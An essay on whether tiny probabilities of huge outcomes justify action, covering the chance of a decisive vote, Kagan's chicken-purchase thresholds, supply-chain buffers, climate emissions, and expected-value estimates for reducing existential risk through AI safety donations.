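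Barnett raises the floor on the chance of a decisive vote slightly, to about 1.4/*n*, by also assuming that the underdog has at least a 15% chance of winning and less than a 1% chance of winning by twenty points or more. Brennan had supposed that the better candidate was worth $33 billion more to the country, and valued a vote at $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. With Barnett's probability and the same $33 billion, the vote is worth about $187.

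These formulas are for a simple majority vote, and they give little reason to expect that a vote in a safe state will be decisive. Gelman notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) that 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election and the chance of a tie is far below one in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's bound, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

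In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes*, Liron and Enoch (2023) question the assumption that the probability curve for a candidate's vote share has a single peak. Suppose the polls give Daisy 52%, but pollsters may have missed a group of voters, in which case she will get about 48%. Or a terrorist attack just before the election might move 4% of voters to her rival. The curve could then have one peak at 52% and another at 48%, with a dip at 50%, where a single vote could change the outcome. Liron and Enoch don't claim to know how often this happens.

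Their cases show that the assumption can fail, but the dip has to be very deep before it affects the conclusion. If each hill is a normal curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance of a tie is still about 5/*n*. It falls below 1/*n* only if the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points. Voters could then predict the result almost perfectly once they knew whether the polls had missed anyone, and election forecasts are rarely that good.

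### Is voting effective altruism?

Effective altruists have used these estimates to recommend voting. 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers that do good, does so in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* It puts the chance of swinging a national election at between one in a million and one in 10 million for people in competitive districts, and argues that this is large given what governments can do.

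In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye defends voting even in Wyoming, where he puts the chance that one vote decides the election at one in 30 billion. He supposes that Superior would eliminate the emissions of all 326 million Americans, and that each American's lifetime emissions can be expected to take at least one life. A vote for her in Wyoming would then save an expected total of about 0.011 lives, or 317 days of one person's life. No president could achieve this alone, but Nye points out that a policy achieving 1% of it would still make the vote worth three days of life.

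In *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), Brennan complains that effective altruists choose the most favourable estimates of the probability that a vote will decide the election. He also complains that they often just make up a value for the difference between the candidates, though they would insist on careful research before giving to a charity. The first complaint has little force now, at least for close elections, but the second is serious. In *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*, Brennan and Christopher Freiman stress doubt about which candidate is better, as Liron and Enoch note.

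Barnett takes this worry seriously too. He describes an experiment in which most people said that taxes on those earning $250,000 or more should go up, but then chose a rate below the one already in force. Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that this argument would apply with much the same force to someone whose vote was certain to decide the election, so it isn't an argument about small chances.

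Chappell is right about that, but the calculation should still include the voter's doubt about which candidate is better. If she is 60% sure that she has picked the better one, and a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right choice would do good, the expected benefit of her vote is only a fifth (60% minus 40%) of what it would be if she were certain. Barnett's $187 falls to about $37, and at 50% confidence it falls to zero.

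Freiman also argues in *A Quick Argument Against Voting* that most people should move the time and energy they spend on politics to more effective private altruism. This is a fair objection to the claim that voting is *effective* altruism. Parfit asked only whether the benefits of voting outweigh its burdens, whereas an effective altruist asks whether another use of the same time would do more good. Benefits worth $37 to Americans may do less good than a few dollars given to very poor people. An hour at the polls probably passes even this harder test for someone in Pennsylvania who already follows politics. It is much less clear that someone in California should spend weeks studying the candidates.

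### The chicken counter

Kagan applies the same reasoning to shopping. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer gains from eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. Since a butcher doesn't order a new bird each time somebody buys one, a single purchase seems to make no difference to any chicken.

But the butcher has to keep track of sales somehow. Kagan supposes that chickens come in crates of 25 and that the butcher orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. He imagines a light over the counter that turns yellow after the 24th sale and red after the 25th. Anyone who buys while the light is yellow causes the butcher to order another 25 birds. Real shops have no such light, so a buyer has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order of 25 birds, and the expected harm is one chicken's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if it takes *T* sales to trigger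 an order of *T* chickens, the expected harm is (1/*T*) × *T*, or one chicken's suffering.

Kagan then corrects this account. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. The 50th buyer turned the light red, but if he had walked past, the next customer would have turned it red instead, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. Whether a buyer makes a difference therefore depends on the size of the cohort, meaning everyone who buys a chicken there that day, and not on his place in the queue. Buyers make a difference only if the total is an exact multiple of 25, and then every one of them does, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them had not bought a chicken. A buyer who knows nothing about the total has a 1-in-25 chance of belonging to a cohort of the right size, so the expected harm is unchanged.

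The expected effect of a purchase changes if the buyer knows more. In Kagan's example, the buyer has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day and that orders go out only when sales reach a multiple of 25. His purchase would bring the total to 67, so it would harm no chickens, and leaving aside any influence on other shoppers, a consequentialist can't object to it. If 74 others were buying, his purchase would be the 75th and would certainly cause an order of 25.

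Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, used a similar argument for vegetarianism in 1980, and *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) quotes the passage. Singer treats a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as equal in value to saving ten for certain. Nye uses the argument to recommend plant-based diets, and also counts the land, water and greenhouse gas emissions involved in raising each bird.

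### Buffers in the supply chain

Budolfson objects that this confuses the average effect of many purchases with the expected effect of one more. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

If sales crossed the threshold, Richard would print 5,000 more shirts. One purchase would therefore add one shirt on average only if it had a one in 5,000 chance of crossing the threshold. But sales have never come within 2,000 of it, so the real chance is close to zero. Although Richard prints about 1.3 shirts on average for each one he sells, buying one more can be expected to add almost none.

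Budolfson thinks the meat trade works similarly. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat left over, which they sell for dog food or animal feed, and this surplus absorbs small changes in demand. Ranchers, he says, tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect the size of their herds. His similar claim about turning off the lights at home is less convincing, because a grid has no comparable surplus of electricity, and over time its generators have to supply whatever its customers draw.

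Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts the point about Richard but denies that shoppers are in the same position. Buffers move thresholds, usually further apart, but don't remove them. A buyer is then less likely to cross one, but Kagan's argument allows for that as long as crossing it has a correspondingly larger effect. To know that a purchase is harmless, a buyer needs to know roughly where the thresholds are and how much everyone else will buy. Budolfson tells us both in Richard's case, but Hedden thinks not even industry experts know both about chickens.

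Hedden also thinks Budolfson looks only at the short term. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money to spend on cattle next year, and may persuade some to keep sheep for wool instead. And he finds it plausible that a chicken's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners. If so, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only about 0.01 to the expected number of chickens raised.

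In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell replies that buffers rule out an effect from a single purchase only if demand is stable or easy to predict. People considering giving up meat for moral reasons have grounds to suspect that others are too, so they can't be sure the next threshold is far away.

Budolfson could still answer that suppliers, like Richard, place their thresholds well away from the sales they expect. A buyer could then know that she was far from a threshold without knowing where it was. Hedden sees little reason to expect this when many producers compete and none of them controls the total. That seems right over several years, since a business that keeps throwing away more and more meat loses money. So Budolfson has shown that expected and average effects can differ, but not that they differ enough in the case of chicken to make buying it harmless.

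Hedden allows two exceptions. The first, which is Kagan's, covers people who have good evidence that they are nowhere near a threshold. Voters often have such evidence, because polls show roughly how close an election is to a tie, so he thinks consequentialism won't always require people to vote. The second involves infinity. Suppose infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip it, but to heaven if only finitely many do. No single switch can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making things worse by flipping theirs, and expected value gives nobody a reason not to.

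### Nefsky's dilemma about climate change

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that expected value gives the wrong answer about greenhouse gases whichever way the numbers turn out. She compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and hardly ever drives, but occasionally takes her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's trips produces as much pollution and pleasure as one of Lavish's Sunday drives.

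If the chance that one drive makes climate change worse is so small that the drive's expected harm doesn't outweigh the pleasure, Lavish does nothing wrong. If the chance is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, because the two drives have the same expected value. Nefsky finds both results hard to believe.

Her case for the smaller figure starts from another of Budolfson's arguments, that if one drive hadn't pushed emissions past a threshold, somebody else's would have done so a fraction of a second later. The economist and philosopher John Broome replies that in a chaotic atmosphere even that delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. She accepts that a drive would make a difference if emissions peaked just as they crossed a threshold, but she thinks this is highly unlikely.

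It would be no stranger for one drive to make a difference than for one purchase to do so in Kagan's shop, where a purchase matters only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. A drive makes a difference if the final level of emissions would have crossed one threshold fewer without it, regardless of which drive pushed emissions past that threshold. That is unlikely for any one drive, but the harm could be enormous. Nye reports an estimate by Avram Hiller that a 40-kilometre drive can be expected to shorten someone's life by 5.37 hours. Hiller assumes one death for every 1,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what an average American is responsible for over a lifetime, and assigns each drive its proportional share of the harm.

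If that is even roughly right, Nefsky has to rely on the other half of her dilemma. Defenders of expected value can say that Lavish behaves far worse than Green because Lavish does this sort of thing all the time. Nefsky replies that Green does nothing wrong on her rare trips, given how little she emits overall and how unlikely each trip is to do harm. Appealing to the low chance of harm comes close to Parfit's third mistake, since five hours of a stranger's life is a lot to take for a change of scenery.

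Her other point, that Green already does so much, is stronger. It supports Nefsky's own view that people only have to keep their emissions low enough over time. But we still need a way to decide what counts as low enough, and the expected harm of a tonne of carbon dioxide is an obvious place to start.

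## A donor with a tiny chance of preventing extinction

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

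Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this thought into a sum. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. Now suppose someone reduces existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, by a millionth of one percentage point. The expected benefit is:

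10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, and that creating a good life is worth as much as saving one. He also gives a version in which future minds run on computers and there could be 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures multiply to 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't change his conclusion because the size of the future dominates the calculation.

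Parfit's voter also multiplies a tiny chance by a huge number of people, but that number can't exceed the US population, which anyone can look up.

### Voting, flying and asteroids

Effective altruists often defend this reasoning by pointing to things that people already do. Robert Wiblin (2012) estimates in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* that a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guesses that a talented person who spent a career trying to avert a global catastrophe would have a chance ten or a hundred times smaller, but the benefit would be far larger. Nobody rejects campaigning merely because it has a small chance of a big result, so he sees no reason to reject a career in preventing catastrophes on that ground.

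Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, adds the example of aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes because of engine failure. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure, and we admire them for it. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic article, *Pascal's mugging*, applies the comparison to AI safety research and treats the case for it as not fundamentally different from the case for voting.

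To judge these comparisons, we need to separate the size of the risk, the amount by which a whole field can reduce it, and the chance that one person's contribution makes the difference. The philosopher Petra Kosonen gives figures for all of them, which a Forum summary of her *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* reports. She assumes a 0.1% chance that AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years, which is deliberately low, since the median expert estimate she cites is 5%. She also assumes that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk, so the field has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A donor who gives $10,000 pays for a hundred-thousandth of the work and so has a chance of one in 10 billion. (This takes the average effect of a dollar as the effect of one more dollar, which, as Budolfson's T-shirts showed, isn't always safe.)

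Lewis mostly discusses the size of the risk, but a donor has to decide based on their own chance of preventing extinction. He thinks nobody should worry about being fooled by a chance of one in a million or more, but he calls one in 10 billion, the chance Kosonen's donor has, "reasonably pascalian". He also points out that we can slice any precaution until each slice looks negligible. Looking both ways before crossing the road once hardly matters, but if people never looked, many would be injured. So he suggests that a chance is large enough if it comes to one in a million on at least one reasonable way of slicing it. By that test, the donor can count the whole billion dollars.

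The comparison with pilots is still weaker than it looks. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so careless training would soon show up in the number of crashes, much as Parfit's reactors would soon produce a catastrophe if engineers ignored small risks. Extinction can happen only once, so the donor has no record of past cases from which to estimate her chance of preventing it. The voter also has only a few chances to change a result, but she can tell roughly how small they are from polls and past elections. Her vote also affects only four years of government, while the donor is trying to protect a future that could last a billion years.

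Asteroids are a better comparison. Lewis puts the chance of an impact large enough to kill everyone at between one in 10 million and one in a million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep looking for asteroids. Such an impact would be a single event with enormous stakes, so neither of those features can be enough to make a precaution foolish. But astronomers can estimate the odds from past impacts and surveys of the sky.

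One of Lewis's readers thinks we should take a tiny probability at face value if good evidence supports it, but not if somebody has more or less made it up. Another describes estimating the effect of a year's AI safety work by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the answer could be out by a factor of 100,000. Lewis replies that we should reduce the estimate to allow for weak evidence, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then use the result like any other probability. That seems right, though the size of the reduction is itself a guess.

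The donation might also increase the risk of extinction. Another of Lewis's readers points out that early safety research might help people build dangerous systems sooner. This possibility reduces the expected benefit of the donation, just as doubt about which candidate is better reduced the value of a vote.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, is the standard illustration of the worry that such calculations can justify anything. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a larger number, and at some point the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars. Almost everyone thinks paying would be absurd.

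Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* bases a mugging on Bostrom's calculation. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger asks Pascal to buy him a pint, because the brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that the plague is real and, if it is, one in a million that the pint will stop it. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, so with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the pint saves an expected ten. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway. The stranger agrees and divides the expected ten lives by a hundred, but replies that saving a tenth of a life is still well worth the price of a pint.

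He adds that every other choice Pascal makes also has a tiny effect on the risk of extinction, even which shop he drives to, because he might crash into a diplomat on the way. If Pascal maximises expected value, he will base his whole life on these far-fetched possibilities.

The general view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any good outcome, some tiny chance of a vast enough good is better (Jeffrey Russell 2021, *On two arguments for Fanaticism*). Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

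One standard response to the mugger, listed in the Forum's article, is to treat a claim of influence as less likely the more people it involves. If the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people is about one in 10ⁿ, he can't raise the expected value of paying him by naming a larger number. The same reasoning would count against Bostrom's calculation, which assumes that people alive now can affect 10¹⁶ lives, unless they had strong evidence that they were in such an unusual position.

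### Ignoring tiny chances

Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose a more direct remedy, which is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Parfit listed this practice as the third mistake. It is hard to decide where to put the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, which people that age ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Either threshold would rule out voting, even in a swing state. Monton thinks the threshold is partly up to each person, and his own is about one in two quadrillion. That is low enough to let Kosonen's donor go on multiplying probabilities by stakes, but it also lets Balfour's Pascal do so.

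A threshold also gives different answers depending on how we describe the risk. A 1% risk of extinction per century is a risk of about one in 5.2 billion per minute, as the Forum's article points out. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would take the risk seriously when considering the whole century but ignore it when considering each minute separately.

Rejecting fanaticism has other drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. Imagine starting with a certain good and repeatedly trading it for a vastly greater one, with a chance 1% lower than the last. After two thousand steps, the chance is below two in a billion. They call anyone who accepts each step and the whole series reckless. Anyone who refuses some step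 is timid, since he turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Anyone who accepts every step but refuses the series must deny that "better than" is transitive, the kind of assumption Parfit chose to keep in the Drops of Water.

Hayden Wilkinson's "Indology" argument, which Russell examines, is that someone who avoids fanaticism may have to base choices partly on things they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient India. It would be strange if the decision to support asteroid research depended on that history. But expected value isn't the only alternative. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that we may give worse outcomes more weight than expected value does. This doesn't necessarily favor donating, because a long future full of suffering would be worse than extinction, and someone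 cautious about the worst outcomes might prefer not to risk it.

Kosonen's objection to thresholds comes closest to Parfit's chapter. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of hitting it and a small cost to launch. The asteroid will almost certainly be destroyed if everyone launches, but if everyone ignores tiny chances, nobody launches and everyone dies. To avoid this, people who ignore tiny chances have to consider what they and others could achieve together.

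The donation would then be easier to justify. On Kosonen's figures, the whole field has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the risk from AI is 5% rather than 0.1%, the chance is 1 in 2,000, which is above both. The same reasoning doesn't help the mugger, because his story would be no more likely to be true if a billion people paid him.

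But a reader of the Forum's summary asks why a utilitarian should care about a collective probability, since no one can choose what everyone does and each person's act changes the probability of the outcome only slightly. Parfit changed his mind in 1988 and took much the same view, deciding that the expected effects of single acts made the appeal to sets of acts unnecessary. People who ignore small expected effects can't use that solution, so they need some other reason to consider the group. It is simpler to count each launch at its expected value and accept that muggers will sometimes be a problem.

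Daniel Kokotajlo (2018) takes a sensible middle position in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*. He finds it hard to think of a view that undermines the case for the main projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for voting, seat belts and safer reactors. But he also thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else no matter how small the chance of success, even one in a quadrillion.

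### Thorstad's three mistakes

The argument so far assumes that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives is correct. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. The journal *Ethics* later accepted the paper.

He first objects to using cumulative risk (the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods) instead of period risk (the chance in one period, such as a century). If the risk per century is *r*, humanity survives *N* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century must be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). Yet many longtermists, who think we should give great weight to the far future, put the risk this century at 15 to 20%. At a constant risk of 20%,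 the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about two in 10 billion. So a cut in cumulative risk that looks tiny could require every future generation to be about a hundred thousand times safer than ours.

Thorstad's second target is the neglect of background risk, meaning all the other things that could kill everyone. His example is a biosecurity model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which a $250 billion programme reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its size. They suppose that ten billion people at a time would otherwise live for another million years, which makes 10¹⁶ life-years. If the biological risk is 1% per century, the programme costs:

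$250 billion ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶) = $0.25 per life-year

But if the total risk is 20% per century, people saved from a plague will probably die out from something else fairly soon. Humanity can expect only about four more centuries, not ten thousand. Thorstad's corrected formula, with *b* for biological risk and *r* for total risk, gives the life-years gained as:

10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

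With *b* at 1% and *r* at 20%, this comes to about 2.5 billion life-years, or $100 each, if the programme lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, each life-year costs $500. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is $100 per life-year, so the programme goes from four hundred times better than those charities to about as good or five times worse. It looks much worse than that under some of the original estimates of biological risk, which were far below 1%.

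In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues more generally that a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make reducing that risk astronomically valuable. Suppose each century is equally valuable and equally risky. At 20% risk, a humanity that is sure to survive this century can expect five centuries on average, including this one. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the chance of getting them by 20 percentage points, which is worth one century. At 1% risk, the expected future is a hundred centuries, but removing the risk raises the chance of getting them by only one percentage point, which is again worth one century. To show that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable, people who think the danger is very great also need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

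The remaining mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. For decades, women in most rich countries have had too few children to replace the population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's estimate, if humanity stays on Earth, is more than a million times higher. Thorstad is unconvinced by two arguments that fertility will recover. One is that groups with large families will come to dominate, but fertility is falling in those groups too. The other is that technology will make raising children easier, but washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop fertility from falling elsewhere.

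### Ord's reply and the chance of a safe future

Ord replied in comments on the Forum's copy of Thorstad's paper. He objected to the title's allusion to Parfit, because Parfit had criticised mathematics built into common-sense morality, whereas Thorstad was only questioning assumptions about future risk and population. The objection is fair, since nobody in the dispute credits each donor with an equal share of a rescue or refuses to count small chances, and both sides multiply in the same way. Still, leaving out background risk can change a cost by a factor of four hundred, as much as most of Parfit's mistakes do.

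Ord agrees that surviving for a billion years requires very low risk, but denies that the donor has to bring this about. He argues that some chance of the risk falling anyway is enough. The nautilus and its relatives have lasted about 500 million years, so such low risks occur in nature. Ord thinks a one-in-a-million chance of reaching them would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and he estimates that the chance is much higher.

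A one-in-a-million chance of safety reduces the expected future from 10¹⁶ lives to 10¹⁰, so Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in extinction risk is worth a hundred lives instead of a hundred million. To get back to astronomical figures, we need either a better chance of safety or a larger future, such as one spread across many stars. Ord sees the difficulty with relying on larger futures. He suggests that a better criticism than Thorstad's would accept the expected values as roughly right but question whether we should act on them when they come mostly from the extreme end of the range.

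A higher chance of lasting safety is easier to defend. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. Some dangers, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, are transitions that don't recur every century if we get through them. We are also unsure how high the risk is, and this uncertainty raises the chance of long-term survival. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century, it averages about 10%. A constant 10% risk would give humanity about one chance in 40,000 of lasting a hundred centuries. The uncertain risk gives it about a 45% chance, because the risk is as likely as not to be low, and then we would probably survive.

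This is a good objection to Thorstad's constant rate, though it doesn't show that 5% is the right figure for a billion years of safety. Thorstad points out that one careless generation can undo the work of many. If humanity aims at a risk of one in a million per century and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Ord thought this part of the paper was very good. He suggests a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget, but it is hard to see who would enforce it.

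The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, relies on larger futures instead. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Reducing the risk is then a hundred times less valuable, but this hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² people. Falling birth rates also make little difference to the argument if there is even a 1% chance that our descendants will choose to have a very large population.

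This arithmetic is correct, and it shows that Thorstad can't defeat the largest estimates by removing a few zeros. But the result then depends entirely on the probability of the largest futures, for which there is hardly any evidence. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the expected value of the future is probably infinite. In that case any act with the slightest chance of preserving it has infinite expected value, including giving someone a mosquito net, so the donor can't use the calculation to choose between such acts.

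Kosonen's donor can avoid these extremes. According to Kosonen, giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, saves about 2.5 lives. With Thorstad's constant 20% risk of extinction per century and ten billion lives per century, surviving this century is worth about 50 billion lives, so a one-in-10-billion chance of securing that survival is worth about five. If the population declines as Geruso and Spears project, that chance is worth two or three lives. With a 5% chance of 10¹⁶ future lives, it is worth 50,000.

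The donation to AI safety does about as much good as the nets even on pessimistic assumptions about the future, and far more if there is a decent chance of a long and safe one. All these figures depend on the guess that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of a 0.1% risk. If the true effect is ten times smaller, the nets do more good on both pessimistic assumptions. The donor would learn more by studying how much the money can reduce the risk than by estimating how many people could live around other stars.
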